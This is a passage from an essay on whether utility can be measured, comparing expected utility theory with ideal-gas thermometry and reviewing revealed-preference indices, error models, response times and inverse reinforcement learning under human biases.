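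Even the 4% error is too large for some questions. Under the theory, the third city is 0.01 worse than Cardiff, but the correct difference is 0.05, so the theory is again wrong by a factor of five.

### Success at one task and failure at another

The economist Milton Friedman defended the use of false assumptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Early experiments had suggested that people are not ideal maximisers, and the experimenters wanted economists to base their models on how people actually behave. Friedman replied that a model's assumptions may be false as long as its predictions are accurate in the area it is meant for.

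Weatherson agrees with this much. He borrows an example from the philosopher of science Michael Strevens. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays roughly constant at a constant temperature. The standard explanation uses a model in which gas molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules collide all the time, but this makes hardly any difference to pressure times volume. The model's success is evidence that we can ignore the collisions.

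Collisions make a big difference, however, to how fast a gas spreads from an open container. The size of an idealisation therefore depends on what we want to predict, and we can't determine it by counting collisions. Friedman similarly noted that air greatly affects the fall of a feather but hardly affects a baseball dropped from a low height.

Weatherson thinks Friedman was then wrong to take the success of maximising models in other parts of economics as indirect support for the hypothesis that there is less racial and religious discrimination in more competitive labour markets. This would be reasonable if the earlier successes showed that people really are maximisers. But if they show only that departures from maximising have little effect on, say, prices, those departures could still affect discrimination. Weatherson concludes that economists have to test each new prediction separately.

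Bob McGrew, another commenter, objects that we can carry an idealisation over to a new case if we know why it worked in the old one. Collisions between gas molecules scatter them at random, which hardly changes the average number that hit the walls, so we can ignore collisions whenever only that average matters. Similarly, markets may behave as though everyone were rational because the marginal trader sets the price and irrational traders go out of business. Weatherson accepts that the inference is better when the two cases are closely related.

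McGrew's explanation may support some uses of expected utility theory, but not using it to measure an individual's utilities, because the traveller won't go out of business if she weights probabilities oddly. Charles Plott, an experimental economist, opens *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) by explaining that economists study individuals because they want to understand groups, and have mostly not been interested in what goes on inside people's heads. A theory could be excellent for understanding groups and still be wrong about what any particular person wants.

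The same can happen when the theory predicts one person's choices. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, discuss a model in which someone buys house insurance because she maximises expected utility and is averse to risk. If the model also predicts that she insures her car and boat, they would keep it even though she sometimes plays poker with friends. They would also keep it if other evidence showed that she doesn't maximise expected utility, though they might then be less confident in its predictions about new cases.

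That is sensible advice for predicting insurance. But suppose she will pay at most $500 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10,000. If she maximises expected utility, losing $10,000 must be 100 times as bad for her as losing $500. If she instead gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.05, it is only 20 times as bad. Both accounts predict that she will pay up to $500 for any other policy against the same risk. The expected utility model could therefore predict her insurance choices perfectly and still overstate by a factor of five how bad the larger loss is for her.

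### Measuring with the law in doubt

The comparison has a more basic problem. We can discover that carbon dioxide departs from the gas law because pressure gauges and measuring vessels work whether or not the law is true. We have no such instrument for utility, so we infer the traveller's utility for Bangkok from her choices, using the theory whose accuracy we want to check. If the theory is wrong about her, the utility is probably wrong too, and we couldn't tell from the figure of 0.75.

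Temperature is a better parallel than pressure or volume, because scientists once had the same difficulty with it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, states what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
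3. This requires a law, X = f(Y).
4. We cannot test the law by experiment, because we would have to know X already.

For the traveller, X is her utility for Bangkok and Y is the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent. The function f(p) is p in expected utility theory and w(p) in rank-dependent theories.

The ideal gas law made a considerable difference to the measurement of temperature. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all be marked to agree at 0 and 100 °C, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was best by mixing hot and cold water and comparing the thermometers' readings with the mixture's calculated temperature. At a calculated 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2.

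De Luc considered this a triumph for mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected this assumption and argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that they were colder. Correcting someone's utilities with prospect theory, as Bleichrodt and his colleagues did, has the same weakness, because any errors in the theory can carry over into the corrected utilities.

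### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory of heat. A bath of liquid has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, and we have reason to distrust the type. Regnault called the requirement that thermometers of the same type agree "comparability."

Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass showed 354 °C, and one made of crystal showed 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had proved only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals,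 not that it was correct.

We can apply the same test to utility. The certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent methods both rely on expected utility theory, so they count as instruments of the same type. In Wakker and Deneffe's medical experiment, the average utility of surviving for about 11 years was roughly 0.3 by the certainty-equivalent method and 0.535 by the probability-equivalent method. The two methods disagree, as mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass do. The test assumes only that surviving for 11 years has the same utility for a person whichever question we ask, so it doesn't require a rival theory of choice.

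Someone could deny even that and say that people construct a new preference for each question. Then the two methods would not conflict, but there would be no single utility for either to measure.

Agreement between methods would not be enough, though. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter of Chang's book, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature. If the true temperature were the square of what air thermometers show, the thermometers would still agree with each other. Similarly, if several methods all gave 0, 0.75 and 1 for the traveller's three cities, their squares would agree just as well, and so would their negatives. We can at least feel that boiling water is hotter than ice, which is crude independent evidence of which temperatures are higher, but the traveller's choices alone provide no similar evidence about utility.

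Sherry (2011) distinguishes thermoscopes, which show only whether one thing is hotter than another, from thermometers, which show by how much. Sherry credits Joseph Black's work in about 1760 with making this distinction possible, and argues that this history is a better guide to measuring mental attributes than the models of measurement theory. If so, to learn whether utility is measurable, we should look for the kind of evidence that gradually turned thermoscopes into thermometers, rather than expect a theorem to settle the question.

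### Using less and less gas

Air thermometers agreed with each other, but not with thermometers that contained other gases. Regnault found that at about 320 °C, the reading from a thermometer containing one such gas differed from that of an air thermometer by almost 3 °C. Later physicists avoided this problem by using less gas.

Suppose we keep a gas in a vessel of fixed size, assume that its temperature is proportional to its pressure, and set the temperature of melting ice at 273.15 K. We then put the vessel in boiling water, which is really at 373.15 K. If van der Waals's equation is right, we will get these readings:

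| Volume per mole of gas | Carbon dioxide | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4 litres | 373.87 K | 373.42 K |
| 224 litres | 373.22 K | 373.18 K |
| 2,240 litres | 373.16 K | 373.15 K |

Each time we use a tenth as much gas, the error falls to about a tenth. Someone who had never heard of van der Waals could see the two gases' readings getting closer and extrapolate both columns to the same limit. A gas thermometer can't work without gas, but the limit is still the temperature of an actual pan of water. We can also explain why the readings converge, since the size and attraction of molecules matter less when the molecules are farther apart.

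William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a concept of temperature independent of any physical thermometer. He defined one in terms of ideal heat engines, and argued that a thermometer containing an ideal gas would agree with it. To estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal, he used an experiment that itself required temperature measurements, so his procedure was partly circular.

This circularity does little harm when the correction is small. If a thermometer needs a correction of 0.7 degrees, and we calculate the correction with temperatures that are wrong by 0.2%, the correction will be wrong by only about a thousandth of a degree. We can then repeat the calculation with better temperatures. Correcting utilities is harder because we have no good first approximation when two methods give 0.3 and 0.535 for the same outcome.

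### Whether people have such a limit

For people, the equivalent of using less gas would be a change in the circumstances of choice that makes different methods of measuring a person's utilities agree more and more closely. Practice is the most promising candidate. Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is that people have coherent preferences but may need experience and incentives to find out which choices satisfy them. On this view, someone who makes the Allais choices in an experiment may not yet have worked out what she wants.

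Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory from experiments that count against it, because defenders can always say that the participants needed more practice. They therefore work out what distortions we should expect in experiments if the hypothesis is true, and how experimenters could control for them. A defender could also specify in advance how much practice is enough, or how quickly the violations should disappear. We can make this kind of prediction for a gas thermometer, whose error should fall to a tenth each time we use a tenth of the gas.

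There is some evidence that experience helps. According to Schwarz, the weights people give to chances tend to be closer to the actual probabilities when they have experienced those probabilities as frequencies in repeated trials, instead of only being told them. But repeated markets do not always remove the anomalies.

Even if practice made people consistent, it might do so by changing what they want. Using less gas in a thermometer doesn't change the water being measured, but practice changes the person whose utilities we are measuring. Suppose someone faces the same gamble a hundred times and learns to choose whatever pays best on average. This is a good policy for a hundred gambles, but she may also apply it to a single gamble that she would have refused before. Her measured utilities may then reflect the training rather than what she wanted before it. We could check this by training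 people in different ways. If, whichever training they had, their utilities afterwards matched the rough estimates that the same method gave beforehand, that would be good evidence that practice reveals preferences. Practice is also impossible for many important choices, such as whether to have a risky operation.

High stakes give people a reason to think carefully, but they also change the options. We can't measure the utility of $25 by offering someone millions. It also isn't obvious that high stakes make people more consistent. Some people choose inconsistently in a version of the Allais choices with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, though they only imagine winning them.

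Simple options might also reduce mistakes. The simplest options are certain outcomes, and nobody can violate independence when there are no gambles. But then the traveller's choices reveal only the order of her utilities. If we keep a small amount of risk, we need probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the weights in the earlier table cause the largest relative errors. A gas thermometer becomes more accurate as its gas gets thinner, and it still measures temperature. Removing risk from the traveller's options, however, makes her choices easier to reconcile with expected utility theory mainly because they then contain less information about the distances between her utilities.

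### From the theorem to real people

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, ask how we could learn anything about real people's beliefs and desires from a representation theorem. They point out that even perfect obedience to the axioms doesn't guarantee that we can. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem yields the same utilities as before the blow, which no longer describe what he wants.

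To argue that such a mind is impossible, one needs a further claim about how desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not prove. Meacham and Weisberg consider five such claims and reject them all.

**The actual view** is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and the theorem's utilities are their real utilities. This is like claiming that carbon dioxide obeys the ideal gas law exactly. Besides the Allais choices, Meacham and Weisberg cite everyday counterexamples. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though either trip would save them $10.

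The best reply is that many apparent violations come from describing the outcomes too narrowly. Schwarz points out that expected utility theory allows people to care about risk, fairness or regret. Perhaps the shopper enjoys a bargain. The theory also doesn't require people to calculate anything, so someone who brushes her teeth out of habit may be maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is just what remains of a person's preferences after we subtract their beliefs. It would then be trivial that people maximise expected utility, and pointless to advise them to do so.

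Schwarz also gives examples that this reply does not cover. People go to the shop for soap and forget to buy it. If you offered someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, she would probably not say "181 and 457", although the answer follows from arithmetic she knows. People are more favourable towards a policy when they hear that 600 of 1,000 people will survive than when they hear that 400 will die. Most of them would deny that they care about the wording, which could otherwise explain the difference. So the actual view is false, even if people violate the theory less often than the experiments suggest.

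The approximate view, or gas law defence, is that people's preferences nearly satisfy the axioms, and that their real utilities are close to those the theorem assigns to similar but consistent preferences. Meacham and Weisberg object that almost anything is approximately true if the standard is loose enough. They think the claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better. But cumulative prospect theory and rank-dependent theories are about as abstract as expected utility theory, and in their view predict people's choices more accurately.

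This test seems too strict, because the ideal gas law would fail it too. Van der Waals's equation is about equally abstract and more accurate, yet chemists have good reasons to use the simpler law. Starmer notes in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) that choosing the best theory requires weighing accuracy against simplicity and ease of use. Plott argued in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986) that economists keep rational choice theory because no alternative "accomplishes so much". Dekel and Lipman add that if a slightly less accurate theory makes intuitive sense, we may trust it more in new cases.

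However, these reasons for using a theory don't make its measurements correct. A chemist who needs the pressure at 1 litre to within 1% has to use the better equation. Similarly, if the traveller's utility for Bangkok is 0.5 once we allow for her weights, the simplicity of expected utility theory is no reason to report it as 0.75.

Meacham and Weisberg also object that an approximate account is too vague to replace our ordinary talk of wants. It implies, for example, that people stake more on what they believe more strongly, which we already knew. Defenders can answer by stating how large the error may be. A range of 0.65 to 0.85 is less informative than a value of 0.75, but it is not vague, and it is more than everyday psychology provides. Justifying the limits is difficult, however, because it requires something like Regnault's test for each person, or at least for similar people.

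**The counterfactual view** holds that if someone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the theorem would describe her utilities correctly. It makes no claim about people's actual preferences. Meacham and Weisberg object that we have no evidence about people who satisfy the axioms. Such a person could follow a different decision rule, or have utilities that depend on the state of the world. They compare the view to the claim that if we were perfect utilitarians, we would have no bodily desires. That may be true, but there are many ways to be a perfect utilitarian. They add that we can't use the view to learn anything about actual people's utilities.

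The gas thermometer suggests a reply to both objections. Nobody has observed a gas with no density, but we have evidence about it because real gases approach it in an orderly way, and we can use the limit to learn about actual temperatures. If people's choices converged similarly with practice, we would have evidence about consistent versions of them. Without such a pattern, the view doesn't specify which consistent version of a person to consider. Someone who makes the Allais choices could become consistent by changing her choice in either the first or the second pair of gambles. For her, $2,500 must have more than 1.03 times the utility of $2,400 if she changes the first choice, and less if she changes the second.

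Another way to gain generality is to prove a theorem that covers inconsistent people directly. Elliott does this in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* because the standard theorem seems to apply only to highly idealised people, who have, among other things, infinitely precise degrees of belief.

**The stipulative view** avoids the need for evidence by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Some scientists similarly held that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature. Nobody can refute a definition, but Meacham and Weisberg object that this one may not pick out anything we care about. If "utility" in the new sense isn't how much someone wants things, we can't find out what she wants by measuring it. Worse, people who violate the axioms have no utilities at all in this sense. A defender could reply that the new quantity might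 still be useful for predicting choices. But showing this would take evidence, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

**The explicative view** adds that the new definition is a good replacement for our ordinary concept. Rudolf Carnap held that such a replacement should be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. Meacham and Weisberg accept that utility as the theorem defines it is simple and precise, but they deny that it is similar enough, since it doesn't apply to most people we ordinarily describe as wanting things. The definition would also make everyone who has utilities an expected utility maximiser by definition, so the concept could not be used to criticise anyone's choices.

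Defenders can reply that a good replacement may correct the original, as a thermometer corrects our impression that a metal railing is colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. But a thermometer gives a reading for both railings, while the theorem gives no utilities to someone who makes the Allais choices. A more promising reply is to define utility with a theorem that has weaker axioms. Meacham and Weisberg set aside theorems outside expected utility theory. A definition based on the rank-dependent formula would apply to many people who make the Allais choices, without implying that they maximise expected utility. We would still need evidence that the resulting numbers describe what people want.

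Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat utility as a theoretical notion that comes from everyday ideas about desire, and to leave psychologists to find out what utility is and how it behaves. Scientists came to understand temperature in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that physicists refine their simple models by adding realistic assumptions, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. The physicists' habit is better for measuring utility. We can begin with 0.75 for Bangkok, check it with a second method, and revise both the figure and the theory if the methods disagree.

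## Inconsistent and noisy choices, and what error models recover

Most people's choices fall somewhere between perfect consistency and chaos. Someone who contradicts herself only occasionally seems close to having a utility function. Whether her choices come close to determining one depends on how we measure her inconsistency and what we assume causes it.

### Afriat's theorem and the cost of a contradiction

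Economists have mostly studied this question with purchases. Suppose someone buys coffees and cakes, and let (2, 4) stand for a basket of two coffees and four cakes. If she buys one basket when another would have cost the same or less, she presumably likes the one she bought at least as much as the other. If the other would have cost less, she must like the one she bought better, because she could have taken the other and spent the money left over on more coffee.

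In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved when a utility function can fit a finite list of someone's purchases. The function must increase with the amount of each good and give each basket the person bought at least as much utility as any other basket they could have afforded. Such a function exists if and only if no chain of these comparisons leads from a basket back to itself with a strict preference along the way. Afriat also showed that if any such function fits, so does a concave one, on which marginal utility never increases. So no finite list of purchases can show that someone's marginal utility increases.

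Here are two purchases that no utility function fits:

| Price of a coffee | Price of a cake | What she buys | What it costs | What the other basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

At the first prices, she pays 10 for (2, 4) when she could have had (4, 2) for 8, so she must like (2, 4) better. At the second prices, the same reasoning implies that she likes (4, 2) better.

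Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious such a contradiction is. According to *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021), it is the most widely used measure of its kind. To compute it, we pretend that she had only some fixed fraction of her money each time, and ignore comparisons with any basket that this fraction could not buy. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradiction disappears. With 90% of her money she would have had 9, still more than the 8 that the other basket cost. With 80% she would have had exactly 8, so neither purchase would show a strict preference, and the index is 0.8. This means we must allow her to waste 20% of her money before any utility function fits her purchases.

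### Why a good fit is not a unique fit

Suppose she had bought the baskets the other way round, (4, 2) when cakes were dear and (2, 4) when coffees were. Each would have cost 8, and the other basket would have cost 10, which was more than she spent. These purchases don't contradict each other, so the index is 1. But at least three different utility functions fit them, where x is the number of coffees and y the number of cakes:

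| Utility function | Utility of (1, 1) | Utility of (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 | 0 |
| −(2^(−x/2) + 2^(−y/2)) | −1.41 | −1.03 |
| The smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y | 3 | 10 |

If the first function is right, she would rather have one coffee and one cake than ten cakes and no coffee. If either of the others is right, she would rather have the ten cakes.

The same three functions also fit her original, contradictory purchases as well as any function can. Under all three, each basket she bought is at least as good as anything she could have bought for 80% of the money. An index of 0.8, or of 0.99, shows that some utility function almost fits a person's purchases, but it is not evidence that only one does.

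Hal Varian showed in 1982 how to work out which comparisons between baskets a consistent list of purchases determines. If a shopper buys the basket (4, 2) for 8 when (1, 3) would have cost 7, she likes (4, 2) better, and she must like (5, 3) even more because it contains more of both goods than (4, 2). Her purchases don't determine how (4, 2) ranks against some other baskets. More purchases at different prices shrink this set of baskets, but they reveal only her ranking, not how much more she likes one basket than another.

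When a person's purchases contradict each other, the researcher must also decide which comparisons to override. In 2018, Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill proposed choosing a family of utility functions and picking the member that conflicts least with the purchases. They split the remaining conflict into a part that comes from the person's inconsistency, which no utility function could remove, and a part that comes from choosing too narrow a family. This split helps compare families, but the researcher still chooses the family, and that choice fills the gaps in Varian's region.

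### How far people are from expected utility

To learn about distances between utilities, we can replace the coffees and cakes with money that depends on a coin toss. Let (4, 2) now stand for $4 if the coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails. Someone who maximises expected utility, and who buys some of each, buys amounts x and y such that

(probability of heads × u′(x)) / (probability of tails × u′(y)) = (price of heads) / (price of tails)

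where u′ is marginal utility, the value to her of a little more money. If she buys (4, 2) when a dollar on tails costs twice as much as a dollar on heads, an extra cent must be worth half as much to her at $4 as at $2.

Two of the functions in the table satisfy this condition. One is equivalent to a logarithmic utility for money, and the other to a utility of −2^(−x/2). Under the logarithmic function, going from $4 to $16 matters twice as much to her as going from $2 to $4, but under the other it matters slightly less than going from $2 to $4. So even if someone's purchases fit expected utility theory exactly, seeing only a few of them may not be enough to determine the distances between her utilities.

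Echenique and his colleagues measure how far a person is from fitting the theory. They let her treat the coin as biased, differently for each purchase, and find the smallest bias that makes all her purchases fit a single concave utility function. This gives a number e, where 1 + e is the largest factor by which she has to misjudge the odds. They prove that the same e is enough if she instead misperceives relative prices, or if her utility for money fluctuates.

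Taken alone, her original purchase of (2, 4) when tails cost twice as much as heads has a critical cost efficiency index of 1, because there is no other purchase for it to contradict. But she could have bought (4, 2), which offers the same chances of $2 and $4, for 8 instead of 10. Her choice fits expected utility theory only if she thinks tails is at least twice as likely as heads, so e is 1.

The older index doesn't detect this because it allows any utility function for pairs of amounts, including one on which she likes money more when the coin lands on tails. It also deals with contradictions by shrinking the budget, whereas expected utility theory restricts how a person responds to relative prices. When both tickets are equally likely to pay, buying more of the pricier one wouldn't be sensible whatever the size of her budget.

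Echenique and colleagues calculated e for 3,724 people in three large surveys, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States. Each person divided points between two accounts on 25 budget lines, and each account was equally likely to be the one that paid. Only five people made choices that fitted expected utility theory exactly. The median e was about 2.7 in the Dutch survey and 2.5 and 2.1 in the American ones, so the typical person would have had to misjudge the odds at least once by a factor of more than three. People with a perfect score on the older index varied as much in e as everyone else. The correlation between the two measures had the expected sign but was weak, between −0.11 and −0.35.

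These figures probably make people look more irrational than they are, because e depends on a person's worst choice and can be large even when almost nothing is at stake. If someone buys (3, 3.01) when tails costs twice as much as heads, e is 1, the same as for (2, 4), even though she has wasted only about 0.1% of her money. One participant in the surveys kept close to equal amounts in both accounts and had a perfect score on the older index but a large e. A statistical test that allowed for people misperceiving prices could reject expected utility for at most 30% of the Dutch participants and 11% and 21% of the American ones, but the results depended heavily on how much misperception the test allowed.

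Still, e helps to answer whether nearly consistent choices nearly determine utility. If e is 0, buying (4, 2) when tails costs twice as much as heads implies that an extra cent is worth exactly twice as much to her at $2 as at $4. If she may misjudge the odds by a factor of 1.5, it could be worth anything from 1.33 to 3 times as much. If she may misjudge them by a factor of 3.5, as the median participant in one of the American surveys did in her worst choice, the ratio could be anywhere from 1, the lowest value that a concave function allows, to 7. A small inconsistency therefore widens the range a little, but ones as large as those in the surveys can leave it very wide.

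### Whether repetition makes people consistent

Practice was the most promising way to bring people's choices closer to consistency. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) tested whether people become more consistent just by facing the same choices again, without feedback or new information. At laboratories in St Andrews and Bonn, 308 participants saw each of 15 menus five times. Each menu offered two to four lotteries with prizes of up to £24 or €24. At the end, participants played out one of their choices for real money. They could also decline to choose from a menu. Postponing the choice cost 50p only if that menu was the one that counted, so the expected cost was less than a penny.

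The proportion of participants whose choices in a round fitted some ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, and the proportion whose choices fitted expected utility theory rose from 24% to 40%. The proportion who violated transitivity fell from 25% to 12%, but the proportion who violated independence fell only from 32% to 25%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

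Memory alone doesn't explain this improvement, since someone who just repeated her earlier answers would have repeated her contradictions too. Some evidence also suggests that people were working out what they wanted. When someone had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked which lottery she now preferred, without telling her which choice had come later. People preferred their last choice in 71% of cases and their first in 25.5%. However, this would also happen if people had formed a new preference during the experiment instead of discovering an old one.

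Some of the apparent inconsistency may be indifference. If we count someone who switches between two lotteries as liking them equally, 26% of the participants fit a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and 17% fit expected utility theory. More than half of the 26% would not fit a single ranking without this allowance for indifference.

The experiment supports the hypothesis that practice helps, but 60% of people still violated expected utility theory in the last round. The test of independence was also less demanding than the Allais choices, using one pair of lotteries with equal expected values and a second pair with each chance of winning cut in half.

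Even perfect consistency would not have determined the participants' utilities, because the menus were not designed for that. These two utility functions lead to the same choice from every one of the 15 menus:

| Prize | 0 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 0 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Utility of someone who mainly wants to win something | 0 | 0.97 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 1 |

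Under both functions, the best lotteries are those with the lowest chance of winning nothing. A participant who got tired and began choosing those lotteries as a rule of thumb would also have become more consistent, and the experiment could not distinguish her from someone who had discovered a square-root utility.

### Inferring strength from frequency

Inconsistency can make utility harder to measure, but if we know how people make errors, we can use how often they choose an option to infer how much they want it. The usual approach is a random utility model, in which a person adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total.

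In the most common version, the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B, measured in units that depend on how large the errors are, and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. If d is 0, she chooses A half the time. If d is 1, she chooses it about 73% of the time, and if d is 2, about 88%.

Suppose the traveller chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam in 73% of trials and Cardiff over Amsterdam in 88%. The logit model implies that their utilities exceed Amsterdam's by about 1 and 2, so Bangkok's utility is about halfway between those of the other two cities. We learn this without offering her gambles. If she had made no errors, she would have chosen Bangkok and Cardiff over Amsterdam every time, and we would know only that she prefers both to Amsterdam.

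However, the answer depends on the shape of the errors. The table shows what the same two frequencies imply if the error in each comparison has a different distribution, again with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1:

| Distribution of the error | Ratio of the two utility differences | Utility of Bangkok | How often she should choose Cardiff over Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all errors within a range equally likely) | 1.65 | 0.61 | 65% |
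| Normal (the bell curve) | 1.92 | 0.52 | 71% |
| Logistic (the logit model) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Cauchy (very large errors fairly common) | 2.87 | 0.35 | 83% |

The last column shows that we can partly test these assumptions by watching her choose between Cardiff and Bangkok. A few dozen trials might be enough to rule out the uniform distribution if the Cauchy one is correct. Distinguishing the logistic from the normal would take a couple of thousand, but that distinction matters less because both give Bangkok nearly the same utility.

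The test works only if the errors have the same distribution for every pair of cities. If she finds Cardiff and Bangkok easier to compare than Cardiff and Amsterdam, her errors may be smaller for the first pair. A model that lets the size of the errors vary freely from pair to pair could fit any three frequencies that agree with some ranking of the cities. Probability weights that depend on the prizes create the same difficulty.

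### When the majority choice is misleading

All four distributions in the table are symmetric, so errors in favour of one city are as likely as equally large errors in favour of the other. The traveller therefore chooses her preferred city more than half the time. But if the errors are asymmetric, even the order of the utilities inferred from her choices can be wrong.

Suppose she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam by 1 unit. On 60% of occasions an error lowers Bangkok's advantage by 2, perhaps because she thinks of the long flight, and on the other 40% an error raises it by 3. The errors average zero, since 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. But Bangkok's advantage at the moment of choice is −1 on 60% of occasions, so she usually chooses Amsterdam.

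Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that response times can help. They assume that people choose faster when one option seems much better than the other at that moment. Suppose that, for every time limit, the traveller makes at least as many choices of Bangkok as of Amsterdam within that limit. Then she likes Bangkok at least as well, whatever the shape of the errors, as long as they average out to zero. The argument has three steps:

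1. Choices within a given time limit are those in which one city's momentary advantage is above some level.
2. So, for every level, advantages at least that large favour Bangkok at least as often as they favour Amsterdam.
3. Bangkok's average advantage therefore can't be negative, and this average is her real preference, because the errors cancel out.

In the example, the traveller chooses Amsterdam more often but takes longer to do so than when she chooses Bangkok. The condition fails for both cities, so we cannot tell from the response times which she prefers. But they do give us reason not to assume that she prefers the city she chooses more often. If we also knew exactly how speed depends on the size of an advantage, we could calculate Bangkok's average advantage, 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and recover her preference for Bangkok.

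This replaces an assumption about the shape of the errors with one about speed, which is an improvement because we can observe speed. But Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people took longer over more complex menus and became much faster with repetition, so a quick choice late in an experiment may not show a stronger preference than a slow one early on. The method is safest for repeated choices between the same two options under similar conditions. It also assumes that errors average out to zero. If thoughts of the flight put her off Bangkok every time, her choices and response times would look the same as those of someone who wanted to go to Amsterdam.

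### What a known bias can reveal

Random errors are only one kind of irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how different biases affect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways, and compared them with a perfectly rational person. In each case, the inference used the correct type and strength of bias.

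In small, randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions, an observer who watched for long enough could learn more about an agent's reward function from biased choices than from rational ones. Every type of bias except one based on prospect theory had this effect at some strength. At other strengths, the same biases often made inference harder.

This is because a rational person may do the same thing whatever her reward function is. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged smoothly into traffic regardless of how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered a lot to her, and merged otherwise. An observer trying to identify which of four possible reward functions was correct learned almost nothing from watching the far-sighted driver, but got about half of the information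 needed from watching the short-sighted one.

Random errors can reveal information about preferences, as in the example of the traveller's choice frequencies. Chan and his colleagues prove that in some cases with only two actions, a rational person's behaviour gives no information about which of many reward functions she has, but the behaviour of someone who follows the logit model identifies the reward function completely. A rational person always takes the better action, whether it is slightly or much better, but how often an error-prone person takes it depends on the size of the difference.

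These simulations don't show that irrational people are easier to understand in general, partly because the observer in them only watches. A rational traveller's choices among cities reveal nothing about distances, but we can measure her utilities as precisely as we like by asking her about gambles. The finding also depends on the observer knowing the bias. With real people, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, we lack direct access to the true reward function, so we can't easily check whether we have identified the bias correctly. Their work does show that violating the rationality axioms need not destroy the information in someone's choices.

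### When the assumed bias is wrong

Observers rarely know exactly how someone makes mistakes. Chan and his colleagues also tested an observer that wrongly assumed every simulated person followed the logit model. Its inferences were often worse than its initial guess, made before seeing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she has not noticed a larger one farther away. An observer who thinks she makes only random errors concludes that she doesn't much want the larger one.

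However, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed random errors. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which wrong assumptions are harmless. They use two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to recommend the same best policies as the true one, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation. The stronger requires it to rank *all* policies in the same order. They find that:

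- If the observer assumes the logit model, the best policies come out right as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes. The complete ranking comes out right only if the observer's sole mistake is about how large the person's errors are.
- If the observer assumes that the person always acts optimally, no mistake in that assumption is harmless by either standard.
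- Under nearly any natural assumption, a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values later rewards, can make even the best policies come out wrong.

The traveller's three cities illustrate the difference between the two standards. Suppose her errors are normally distributed, so that her utility for Bangkok is 0.52, but an observer assumes the logit model and infers 0.50. The observer correctly concludes that Cardiff is best, but wrongly ranks a policy that sends her to Cardiff with a probability of 51% and otherwise to Amsterdam above one that always sends her to Bangkok. Ranking such policies correctly requires the distances between her utilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the distances inferred depend on the error model.

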